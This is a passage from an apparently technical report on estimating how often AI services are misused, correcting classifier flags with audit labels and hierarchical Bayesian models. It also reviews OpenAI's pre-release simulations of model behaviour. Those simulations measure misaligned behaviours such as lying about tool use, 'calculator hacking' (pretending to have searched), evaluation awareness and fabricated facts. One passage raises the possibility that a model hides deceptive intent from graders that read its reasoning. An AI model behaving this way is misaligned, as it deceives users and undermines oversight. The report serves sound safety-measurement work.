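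COVID-19 studies have used most of these parts. *Routine Hospital-based SARS-CoV-2 Testing Outperforms State-based Data in Predicting Clinical Burden* (2021) applies the same formula to the share of positive tests and lets the log-odds of prevalence vary over time. *Ethnoracial Disparities in SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence in a Large Cohort of Individuals* estimates weekly antibody prevalence over nine months with an autoregressive model, in which each week depends on earlier ones. It takes the test's error rates from 145 known positive samples and 274 known negative ones. *Towards reduction in bias in epidemic curves due to outcome misclassification* lets sensitivity change over time but keeps specificity constant. When misuse is rare, letting the false positive rate change would make more sense, because small changes in it affect the estimate far more than small changes in sensitivity do.

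### Fitting everything at once

Software fits the model by drawing thousands of sets of values. Each set contains a misuse rate for every segment and month, and an s and f for every segment. The software draws sets more often when they match the flags and audit labels well. A set with a lower sensitivity needs a higher misuse rate to produce the same number of true flags, so uncertainty about s automatically widens the credible interval for π.

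Suppose the audit is in January, and the flagged share rises to 0.66% in February. If the analyst treats January's estimates of s and f as exact, the estimated misuse rate is 0.20%, with a 95% interval of 0.18% to 0.22%. That interval covers only chance variation in the number of flags. Including the uncertainty in s and f makes the interval four times as wide, about 0.12% to 0.28%. Most of the extra width comes from sensitivity, because the audit of flagged conversations already gives a good estimate of f.

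An analyst can also estimate s and f first and then add their variances to the final interval, as Lee and colleagues do. This comes close to the joint fit when there are plenty of labels, but loses some information when there are few. If auditors happen to sample too many harmful conversations among the flagged ones, January's misuse rate comes out too high and f too low. A joint fit accounts for the link between these errors, which separate standard errors leave out. Plugged-in error rates also stay fixed at the first audit's estimates, even if later data make them implausible.

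Standard errors can also hide the shape of the uncertainty. When Baxter reanalysed the Santa Clara antibody survey, the posterior for prevalence had a second peak at zero, because false positives alone could have produced all the positive tests. A normal approximation around the best estimate misses that peak. Misuse estimates could have the same problem in a segment where auditors have labelled few flagged conversations.

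In related work on language models as judges, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) fits one model to a small set of answers with both human and judge labels and a much larger set with judge labels only. It restricts the judge's two error rates to 75% credible intervals calculated from the human labels. This reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that do not divide up the data. A version with separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, and the gains were largest when labels were scarce.

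One of those alternatives was joint fitting without the restriction, so the results are better evidence for restricting the error rates than for joint fitting itself. The restriction also biases the estimate when a true error rate lies outside its 75% interval, which should happen about a quarter of the time. A hierarchical prior makes extreme error rates unlikely instead of impossible. Shen and colleagues estimate each group's error rates separately, so labels from other groups don't improve the estimates for a group with few labels.

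FPET also plugs in point estimates, because each country runs it on only its own data, as Mooney and colleagues explain. An AI company has the data for all its segments in one place, so it has less reason to rely on point estimates.

When one source is much larger than the other, a small mistake in a joint model can badly distort the estimate. In London, such a mistake let routine COVID-19 tests outweigh the random survey and halved the estimated prevalence. Flags outnumber audit labels by even more. If conversations from the same account tend to get the same verdict, for example, the binomial distribution makes the flagged share look more certain than it is. The analyst should therefore allow extra variance in the flags and check that the joint estimate for an audit month stays close to the audit's own. If it does not, the analyst can stop the flags from influencing that month's rate, so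 that the audit alone sets it.

### Learning about one segment from the others

Suppose the flagged share is 1.0% in a language that nobody has audited, compared with 0.58% elsewhere. If sensitivity is 80%, misuse could be at the usual 0.1% with a false positive rate of 0.92%, or at 0.63% with the usual false positive rate of 0.5%, and we cannot tell which from the flags alone.

The hierarchical model compares the two explanations using how much segments usually differ. If the standard deviation between segments is 0.3 for log f and 1 for log π, the first explanation requires an f about 2 standard deviations above average, and the second requires a misuse rate about 1.8 standard deviations above average. They are almost equally plausible, so the interval has to cover both. If the standard deviation for log f is 0.6 instead, the first explanation is clearly more likely. Labelling 20 flagged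 conversations in that language would nearly settle which explanation is right, since auditors should find one or two harmful ones under the first and about ten under the second.

The spreads are hard to estimate from a few segments. Gelman and Carpenter had this problem when they fitted a hierarchical model to the Santa Clara data, using 13 studies of the antibody test's specificity but only three of its sensitivity. With a weak prior on the spreads, the 95% interval for prevalence ran from 0 to 16%, even though only 1.5% of people had tested positive. Three studies were too few to rule out very large variation in sensitivity, so the model allowed for a sensitivity as low as 6.5% in this survey, which would mean that most infected people had tested negative.

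A stronger prior, under which sensitivity rarely differs by more than a few points between studies, narrowed the interval to 0.1–2.1%. The median was 1.6% with both priors. A company that has audited only three languages would have to make a similar assumption about its other languages, and should show how much its interval depends on that assumption.

In some segments, the classifier may be too inaccurate for the model to correct its output. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a hierarchical model for judges that score answers on several criteria, with a slope for each criterion that relates the judge's scores to human ones. Five human-scored examples hardly constrain the slope for a single criterion, so the model shrinks it towards the average slope. If much of the posterior for a slope is below about 0.3, the paper recommends investigating the judge's prompt instead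 of correcting its scores. In the misuse model, J (sensitivity minus the false positive rate) corresponds to the slope. If J could plausibly be near zero in some language, the company needs a better classifier or more audits there.

Adding more segments does not always improve the overall estimate. *When Bayes goes bad* examined models that added sampling strata, postcodes and other characteristics one at a time, in a survey with only one data set for estimating the test's error rates. Extra segments can bias the estimate upward. If a segment's log misuse rate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, its mean rate is about 1.6 times its median. A company that splits its traffic into hundreds of small segments with weak priors and adds up their mean rates could report far too much misuse.

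### How segments compare with countries

| Family planning | AI service |
|---|---|
| Country | Segment |
| Year | Month |
| mCPR | Misuse rate |
| Survey | Audit |
| EMU from one record type | Flagged share from one flag type |
| Error variance for each country and record type | s and f for each segment and flag type |
| Share of supply that the records capture | Share of traffic that the classifier checked |

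Flags could come from a classifier that blocks answers, a slower model that reviews conversations afterwards, or user reports. Each type of flag would need its own s and f. The joint model could use several types at once, but classifiers often miss the same conversations, so treating their errors as independent would make the interval too narrow.

The biggest difference is how the proxy responds to a change in the true rate. FPET assumes that EMU rises by 1 point, on average, when mCPR rises by 1 point. If s and f stay fixed, a 1-point rise in misuse raises the flagged share by J points. In a language where J is 0.3, an increase in misuse from 0.1% to 0.2% would raise the flagged share by only 0.03 points, compared with 0.08 in the running example. Copying FPET's equation without including J would therefore understate changes in misuse, most of all in the languages where the classifier works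 worst.

If the error rates change as well, then approximately:

change in flagged share = J × (change in π) + π × (change in s) + (1 − π) × (change in f)

When misuse is rare, the last term matters most. In the example, false flags outnumber true ones by six to one. Clinic records are less prone to false positives because, although they often miss contraceptives that women use, they seldom include large numbers of users who do not exist.

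Audits have an advantage over surveys because auditors label conversations that the classifier has also labeled, so they can count its individual mistakes. Surveys cover different women from those in the clinic records, so analysts can compare only the totals.

Misuse can also change much faster than contraceptive use. One person with a script can send thousands of harmful requests in a day. Such a jump would be almost impossible under a normal distribution for the monthly shocks, so a distribution with heavier tails would work better. Segments can also change together, for instance when someone publishes a way around the safeguards that works in every language. If 20 equally large segments each have an error of 0.5 on the log scale, the error in the overall rate is about 0.11 if the errors are independent and 0.5 if they are identical. The model should therefore include a monthly shock that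 all segments share.

Segments also appear and disappear more often than countries do. A new model version has no audits of its own, so at first its s and f come entirely from the common distributions, with wide uncertainty.

### Six months without an audit

A simplified, invented example shows how much the flags can help. The audit of 5,500 conversations gave a misuse rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.022 percentage points, which is 22% of the rate, or about 0.22 on the log scale. Suppose the true rate then drifts at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2 a month on the same scale.

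Without telemetry, the variance after six months is 0.22² + 6 × 0.2² = 0.288. The standard deviation is 0.54, so the 95% range extends 1.96 × 0.54 = 1.05 either way on the log scale. That is a factor of about 2.9, so the 95% range for the misuse rate is 0.035% to 0.29%.

Suppose the telemetry flags measure the total change in the log misuse rate since the audit, with an error standard deviation of 0.3. Combining the drift variance of 0.24 with the telemetry's error variance of 0.09 gives a variance of 1/(1/0.24 + 1/0.09) = 0.065 for the change. Adding the audit's variance brings the total to 0.114, or a factor of about 1.9. If the telemetry's error standard deviation is 1.0 instead, the factor is 2.6, hardly better than with no telemetry.

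The table compares these ranges with what happens if the drift is twice as large.

| Telemetry | Monthly drift 0.2 | Monthly drift 0.4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| Error of 1.0 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Error of 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

With good telemetry, the range barely depends on the drift, which matters because a company with only a few past audits would have trouble estimating how fast misuse usually changes. But even perfect telemetry would leave the range at a factor of about 1.5, because the flags cannot correct an error in the audit's estimate of the level of misuse.

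If the flags indicate that misuse has doubled, the model's estimate rises by less than that. With a telemetry error of 0.3 and a drift of 0.2, the telemetry gets 73% of the weight on the log scale, and the estimated misuse rate is 0.17% (0.09% to 0.32%). With a telemetry error of 1.0 and the same drift, the weight is 19% and the estimate is 0.11% (0.04% to 0.30%).

An error as low as 0.3 requires a very stable classifier. With a million conversations a month, chance variation in the flags alone contributes about 0.13. To keep the total error at 0.3, the false positive rate can change by only about 0.02 percentage points over the six months, or one extra false flag in every 5,000 harmless conversations. A typical change of 0.08 points would raise the error to about 1.0.

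The range also depends on whether the error applies to the total change or to each month's change. If each monthly change had its own independent error of 0.3, as in FPET's model of yearly changes, the range after six months would be a factor of 2.5 instead of 1.9.

A second audit improves the estimates for earlier months too. Without telemetry, the range for the third month is a factor of about 2.2 when the company first reports it. If another audit of the same quality takes place in the sixth month, the joint fit narrows that range to a factor of about 1.8. The company would then have to revise figures it had already published, as countries do when a new survey changes FPET's estimates for past years.

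### Pinterest's surrogate measure

*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Pinterest uses to measure what share of views goes to content in a given category, such as AI-generated images. The system calibrates a cheap score against labels and then applies it to logs. Pinterest runs about 100 experiments a day through the system, with about 250 groups of users, and labelling a fresh sample for every group would cost far too much.

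The system first divides content into buckets by its score from an existing classifier. A language model labels a sample from all of Pinterest's traffic, which gives the share of each bucket that belongs to the category. For each group of users, the estimate is then:

prevalence = Σ (share of the group's views in the bucket × category's share of the bucket)

The first share comes from the logs and the second from the labelled sample. Pinterest keeps updating the calibration with labels it already collects every day, so the estimates need no extra labelling.

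Xu and colleagues compared these estimates with direct labelling in about 300 audits. The system's 95% interval contained the direct estimate in 92% of them, and the two methods' intervals overlapped in 96%. Xu and colleagues consider the overlap easier to interpret, because the direct estimate also has sampling error. But two correct 95% intervals of similar width should overlap more than 99% of the time if their errors are independent. The intervals failed to overlap in about 12 audits, compared with about two expected by chance.

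The errors are not fully independent, either. Some of the audits compare the system with daily platform-wide estimates, which are more likely to agree with it because they come from the same stream of labels as its calibration. Both methods also rely on a language model's labels, so the audits cannot detect mistakes in those labels. As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labeller's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. For a measured misuse rate of 0.1%, that threshold is only 0.01%.

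The system was less accurate for changes than for levels in one experiment, which filtered out content with high scores in two categories. Direct labelling found reductions of 0.70 and 0.31 percentage points, while the surrogate estimated 1.03 and 0.49. The surrogate therefore overstated both reductions by about half, although Xu and colleagues describe the effects as agreeing in sign and magnitude. This may have happened because the filter and the measurement used the same scores. Content that replaced the filtered items may have had low scores but still belonged to the category more often than low-scoring content usually does. An AI company that blocks conversations using the same classifier it uses to measure misuse could similarly overestimate how much the blocking reduced misuse.

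In an experiment that only changed an icon, neither direct labelling nor the surrogate found a significant difference. Another experiment produced a reduction of about 4%, which was too small for direct labelling to detect. The surrogate detected it by comparing the two groups every day with the same calibration, so most of the calibration error cancelled out. The significance test counts the days on which the difference is positive or negative and treats those days as independent. But the same users stay in each group, so a chance difference between the groups at the start could persist every day and look like an effect.

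Pinterest uses one calibration for all segments. This worked well for countries but less well for subject areas, where, for example, AI-generated images may be more common in art than in home decoration at the same score. Xu and colleagues suggest shrinking each segment's calibration towards the global one, as a hierarchical model would, but have not deployed this.

The method would work badly between infrequent audits of rare misuse because each bucket's share, like precision, changes when misuse becomes more common. With just two buckets, flagged and unflagged, the method would estimate a misuse rate of 0.11% after the true rate rose from 0.1% to 0.2%. More buckets would help somewhat, and Pinterest largely avoids the problem by constantly refreshing. A model that has to be used for six months should hold s and f constant instead.

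### Correcting counts of AI incidents

Another model closely related to the joint model estimates how common different types of security incident are. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) wanted to compare incident records with an expert ranking of risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Three language models sorted 6,639 public reports into 20 categories, and a Bayesian model then corrected each category's count for the classifier's precision and recall (also called sensitivity).

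Precision ranged from 93% for two categories to 13% for weaknesses in the databases that language models search. One category had only one precision check, so its 90% interval was 3% to 78%. The model carried this uncertainty into the final ranking, where many categories could have been ten or more places higher or lower. Kappa for agreement with the experts was 0.20, with a 90% interval of −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may be no better than chance.

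The intervals reflect how little the data show, but some results depend heavily on priors. All 323 direct checks of precision used reports from security databases, so the model used a flat prior for the precision of the 342 reports of wider harms from AI. For 16 of the 20 categories, nobody had measured recall among those 342 reports, and the model assumed it was around 1%. Lambros and Wilson call this prior conservative, but its 95% range would multiply a count by anything from about 28 to 4,000. Misinformation ranks second in the incident data but thirteenth among the experts, and its high rank in the incident data comes mainly from these poorly measured reports.

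One person labelled all 1,200 incidents in the reference set and overruled the language models' majority on 553 of them. A second labeller might have changed many of the estimated error rates. An AI company could make the same mistake if it audited English conversations thoroughly and relied on priors for other languages.

The corrected counts are also not misuse rates, because they include only reported incidents and have no count of total use to divide by. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) comes closer to a rate by adjusting incident counts for exposure and reporting delays, and it models how the counts change over time. But its data come from media reports, with no audit to measure what share of incidents reach the media, so it describes patterns in reporting rather than true rates.

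### Checking a classifier in four countries

Each segment may have little validation data. For example, in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study of ordinary use, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Language models classified each conversation by purpose and by whether the user was asking for information, getting a task done or expressing themselves. One of the researchers then labelled 47 to 50 conversations from each country without seeing the models' answers.

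For purpose, kappa ranged from 0.76 in Nigeria to 0.90 in India. For the other classifier, it ranged from 0.44 in Nigeria to 0.72 in Brazil. With so few labels, each of these last two figures has a standard error of roughly 0.13, so the gap between them is about 1.5 times its own standard error. A hierarchical model would shrink the two countries' error rates towards each other unless more labels confirmed the difference. The labeller also read Urdu and Portuguese conversations in English translation, so some apparent classifier errors in Pakistan and Brazil could be translation problems.

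The classifier for self-expression had a recall of 78% but a precision of only 35%. Multiplying the share of conversations it labelled expressive by 0.35/0.78 corrects for both false positives and missed cases, so where it labelled a fifth of conversations as expressive, the true share would be about 9%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat the uncorrected share as a noisy upper bound. The correction uses precision and recall pooled across all four countries, because at a rate of 9%, a sample of about 50 conversations from one country would contain only four or five expressive ones, too few to estimate that country's recall.

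They also report that this share rose from a few per cent to about a fifth over three years. If the classifier labelled 15% of the validation sample as expressive, its false positive rate was about 10%. That is higher than the total share reported for the early months, so the false positive rate must have been lower then, unless the validation sample was unusual. Some of the reported growth could therefore come from the classifier mislabelling more ordinary conversations as they came to resemble expressive ones. A joint model with a constant f would have counted all of the growth as real.

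## How well one stream of AI data has predicted another

Nobody has tried the joint model on real misuse data, but OpenAI has run a large, related test of how well a substitute measure predicts the rates the company later records in real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the measure's forecasts with the results of three model releases.

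### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT. Analysts draw a random sample of user messages from recent GPT-5.2 conversations and keep each conversation up to that message. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply. Another model, the grader, flags replies that match written descriptions of undesirable behaviour, and the share flagged is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks replies from real GPT-5.4 conversations.

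The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business customers, developers and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others cover deceptive or unhelpful behaviour, such as making up facts.

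These rates measure undesirable replies by the model, not misuse by users. Because the simulation reuses old conversation openings, it can forecast changes in how the model answers but not in what people ask for, which a misuse rate has to reflect. The test still gives an idea of how large the errors can be when one automatically graded rate is used in place of another.

### Simulation against simpler forecasts

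OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares 60 forecasts, one for each of 20 categories in three releases, with production rates. The correlation was 0.91 on a log scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 replies would correspond to a production rate of about 6.7 or 15.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some categories are far more common than others. GPT-5.4's production rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 across categories, and any forecast that ranks the categories roughly correctly will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the previous model's rates.

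The simulation correctly predicted the direction of larger changes more often than Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test built from real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In the nine categories that both methods covered, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

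Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were in the extremism category, where every model had scored zero and the analysts counted a tie as wrong. In the other ten cases, Challenging Prompts was right seven times and the other predictor nine times. Across all 27 changes, including the small ones, Challenging Prompts was right 16 times and the other predictor 20 times.

The team also preregistered three hypotheses, recording them and how it would test them before seeing the results. It filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the production rates.

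The results did not support the main hypothesis that the simulation would predict better than assuming each rate stays the same. The simulation was better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for seven of the categories, from Williams and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4.

| Category | Previous model | Forecast | Production |
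|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Evaluation awareness | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The score depends on how unlikely the observed number of cases was under each forecast, so common categories influence it most. The simulation's large win on lying about tools and its large loss on fabricated facts almost cancel out. The average would have favoured the simulation if fabricated facts were excluded, and the simulation would have lost by much more if lying about tools were excluded. Because the result depends so much on single categories, it cannot settle which forecast is better.

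Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. A company most needs to foresee large changes. But splitting the categories this way favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where the rate changed a lot, and nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

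The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, but the production rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been much closer.

The second hypothesis was that the simulation would beat forecasts based on Challenging Prompts. It did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The team does not count this as confirmation, because it had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the results. Before that correction, p was 0.006.

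The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more. An automated audit of production conversations found none. This conclusion assumes that the audit detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. The main evidence for that assumption is one earlier case, in which a similar audit of simulated replies would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release.

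### Where the errors came from

After a release, analysts can simulate the new model again with openings from its own conversations. This lets them split the forecast error into two factors:

production rate / forecast = (production rate / new simulation) × (new simulation / forecast)

The first factor is the error from the simulation's environment, such as a search tool that behaves differently from the real one. The second is the error from using old openings. If one factor is above 1 and the other is below it, they partly cancel.

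For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8 to the error on calculator hacking.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from that used in production, which they have since fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median environment error of only 1.2. That figure covers disallowed content, not calculator hacking, and it excludes the error from old openings. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

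Some of the error was a fairly constant bias. In the nine disallowed-content categories with figures for all three releases, the forecasts were too low by an average factor of 1.3 to 1.4 for each release. An analyst can remove a constant proportional bias by simulating both the old and the new model and multiplying the old model's production rate by the ratio of the simulated rates, much as FPET uses only changes in the clinic records. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's production rate of 17.9 by that ratio gives about 31, which is closer to the actual 39 than the direct forecast of 25.

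This method is only slightly more accurate on average, with a median error of about 1.4 over the 27 changes, compared with about 1.5 for both the direct forecast and the previous rate. OpenAI compared two simulations in this way when it forecast the effects of GPT-5.6.

Rates also changed between releases. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed when the next model replaced it, although the largest changes came with new models. Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions during each deployment, which may explain some of the variation.

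Chance probably explains some of it too. If the 200,000 GPT-5.1 conversations were spread evenly over four weeks, a category with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would produce about five cases a week. The count could easily go from three one week to seven the next by chance, which would more than double the measured rate.

If misuse varies as much, an audit of a single week could give a poor estimate for the month, so auditors should spread their sample over the whole month.

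### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a dataset from 2023 and 2024. Five OpenAI models wrote new final replies, and the grader checked them for 19 categories of undesirable behaviour.

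About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the production rate, and the correlation was 0.65. For the three models that Williams and colleagues tested both ways, the average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. Predictions from WildChat were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

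The predictions were much worse in six categories related to agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these six categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. They also report an average error factor of 3.6 across eight misalignment categories that include all six, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. An error factor cannot be below 1, so if the six were 37 times worse, the average would be above 27. The 37 may refer to absolute gaps between rates, which tend to be larger for common behaviours. Predictions for the agentic categories also scored significantly worse on a measure that allows for sampling noise, so these categories were probably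 harder to predict, but it is unclear by how much.

Simulating agentic work is difficult even with private data, because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead used a second model to simulate the tools' responses, drawing on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A third model then compared real and simulated runs to identify which was which. At first, it picked the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, after the tool simulator got access to the original run, the code and records of past tool calls.

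OpenAI has since compared two newer models in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both rates are simulated, so the comparison does not test how well either predicts the rate in production.

### Turning past errors into an error variance

An analyst can use past errors to judge how much weight to give a new forecast. The simplest approach is to assume that errors on the log scale follow a normal distribution centred on zero. If 95% of WildChat predictions are within a factor of 11, the standard deviation is log(11)/1.96, or about 1.22. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 would then have a 95% range of roughly 1 to 110 per 100,000.

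In the joint model, the forecast becomes another observation with its own data model:

log(forecast) ~ Normal(log(true rate) + b, σ²)

Here b is the average bias and σ is 1.22. A measurement this uncertain adds little information. In the example of six months without an audit, the misuse rate was uncertain by a factor of 2.9, and adding one unbiased forecast with a σ of 1.22 would reduce that to about 2.6.

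Simulations from recent production data deserve more weight. GPT-5.4's 20 forecast errors have a root mean square of 0.87 on the natural log scale, so the 95% range extends a factor of about 5.5 either way. Excluding calculator hacking lowers the root mean square to 0.56 and the factor to about 3.

Calculator hacking is an outlier, but it is worth keeping in the data even though OpenAI has fixed the suspected cause, because the next software fault could affect a different category. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.56 makes a 21-fold error practically impossible. As with the monthly shocks in the joint model, a distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's t, would work better.

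The 60 errors are also less informative than 60 independent ones, because they come from only three releases. Within a release, a software fault or a change in traffic can push many categories in the same direction. The model should therefore include an error that all categories in a release share, although three releases are hardly enough to estimate its size.

Each category could have its own σ, as each country does in FPET, so that the miss on calculator hacking would add less to the expected error for hate. With only three errors per category, these estimates would need a lot of shrinkage. A misuse rate would be a new category with no past errors, like a country whose clinic records nobody has yet compared with a survey. Its σ would have to come entirely from the common distribution, which would be estimated from categories that all concern the model's behaviour rather than the users'.

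### The same grader on both sides

A σ estimated this way covers only the gap between two graded rates. In these tests, GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies, so any consistent grading mistake affects both rates.

Suppose the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, and the grader catches 80% of the bad replies but also wrongly flags 20 in every 100,000 good ones. It would flag about 28 per 100,000 in both the simulation and the production data, so the forecast would look perfect even though it was nearly three times the true rate. If a new model then doubled the true rate to 20, both measured rates would rise by only 29%, to about 36.

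OpenAI has found mistakes of this kind. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparently worse result for hate on Challenging Prompts, which turned out to come from requests to translate hateful text. OpenAI's policies allow such translations, and a grader that wrongly marks them would do so in both simulated and real conversations. OpenAI also suspects that removing personal details from conversations leads the grader to wrongly mark some replies as fabricating facts.

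Both rates can also be too low. For the misalignment categories, the grader reads the model's written reasoning as well as its reply. If a future model stopped stating in its reasoning that it was about to mislead the user, both rates could fall together while the behaviour continued.

Using a different judge is only a partial check. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a judge found their replies misaligned. Replacing the judge with OpenAI's o3 hardly changed the ranking (rank correlation 0.97), but both judges were OpenAI models and may have made the same mistakes.

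The held-out survey tests of FPET were stronger in this respect, because a household survey measures contraceptive use independently of the clinics. To get comparable evidence, OpenAI would need people to label some of the replies, and could then correct the graded rate for the grader's errors in the same way as a flagged share. At a graded rate of 28 per 100,000, the grader would mark about 196 replies in a sample of 700,000 conversations. People could read all of these, and would find about 56 that were actually bad. The grader would have missed about 14 more, scattered among nearly 700,000 unmarked replies.

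## When a calibration stops holding

Labels like these measure a classifier's error rates on sampled traffic. A company then applies those rates to later traffic, where they may be wrong, and it often cannot tell from its logs whether they are.

In the running example, the flagged share rose from 0.58% in January to 0.66% in February. The rise could mean that misuse doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, that the false positive rate rose from 0.50% to 0.58% with no change in misuse, or that both rose by less, for example to 0.15% misuse and a 0.54% false positive rate. Better detection alone can't explain the rise, because even a classifier that caught every harmful conversation would have flagged only 0.60%.

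Statisticians call this an identification problem. Different values of the unknowns predict the same data, so collecting more data of the same kind cannot determine which values are correct.

A new audit can separate the two explanations:

| | Flagged share | Harmful among 200 flagged labels | Harmful among 5,000 unflagged labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January | 0.58% | 28 | 1 |
| February, if misuse doubled | 0.66% | 49 | 2 |
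| February, if false positives rose | 0.66% | 24 | 1 |

The counts are averages, and chance would typically shift the two February counts for flagged conversations by about five or six. Labelling 200 flagged conversations would therefore usually be enough to answer the question. Labels on unflagged conversations add little information here, but they become essential when sensitivity changes.

### Two assumptions about what stays the same

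Without new labels, the analyst has to assume that some part of the relationship between the classifier's scores and the true labels has stayed the same since the audit. Wu and Resnick (2024) show in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that the common correction methods differ mainly in which part they hold fixed. Each method estimates this relationship from a labelled sample of one dataset, then applies the fixed part to another.

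Some methods assume that the proportion of harmful conversations can change, but that the distribution of scores among harmful conversations stays the same, as does the distribution among harmless ones. For a classifier with a single threshold, this means that sensitivity and the false positive rate stay constant, as the Rogan–Gladen estimator assumes.

Other methods assume a fixed calibration curve, meaning that the share of conversations that are harmful at each score doesn't change. With a single threshold, this means precision and the miss rate stay constant. Pinterest's bucket method relies on a fixed curve, which is why it gave a misuse rate of only 0.11% from February's logs, while Rogan–Gladen gave 0.20%.

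Wu and Resnick suggest choosing between the assumptions by asking which way causation runs. A disease causes symptoms, so patients with the disease should have much the same symptoms whether it is common or rare, which favours fixed score distributions. A comment's words cause readers to find it toxic, which favours a fixed calibration curve. Even then, the curve holds only if the mix of comments at each score stays the same. If two kinds of comment both score 0.8 but readers find only one of them toxic, the curve moves whenever that kind's share of the comments at 0.8 changes.

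Misuse seems closer to the disease, because someone planning a fraud has the plan before typing, and the plan shapes the request. But if the written definition depends only on the text, such as whether a reply contains a usable scam email, misuse is more like toxicity. A new product feature that attracts an unfamiliar kind of harmless conversation could break both assumptions.

To see how much a wrong choice matters, Wu and Resnick simulated pairs of datasets with 20,000 items each. They calibrated a classifier on up to 2,000 labelled items from the first dataset and estimated the rate in the second.

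| What really stayed fixed | Classifier | True rate, first dataset | True rate, second dataset | Estimate assuming fixed score distributions | Estimate assuming a fixed curve |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Score distributions | Strong | 20.0% | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Score distributions | Weak | 20.0% | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 23.1% | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 31.2% | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

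Under the correct assumption, every estimate was within about 1.5 percentage points of the true rate. Under the wrong one, the estimates were moderately inaccurate with the strong classifier and worthless with the weak one. The intervals did not reflect these errors. For the weak classifier in the second row, the 95% interval under the wrong assumption was 22.6% to 25.7%, when the true rate was 60%.

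The direction of the error is predictable. Assuming a fixed curve understates changes in the misuse rate, because no estimate can fall outside the curve's range. Assuming fixed score distributions overstates them. In the last row, this assumption turned a large shift in scores into an estimate of nearly 100%, although the true rate had hardly changed.

A strong classifier offers less protection when the outcome is rare. The classifier in the running example has a J of 0.795, yet the two assumptions give misuse rates that differ by a factor of almost two. If February's extra flags were all false, the fixed-curve estimate of 0.11% would be nearly right, but only because that method's estimate hardly changes under any conditions.

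### Toxic comments in 2022

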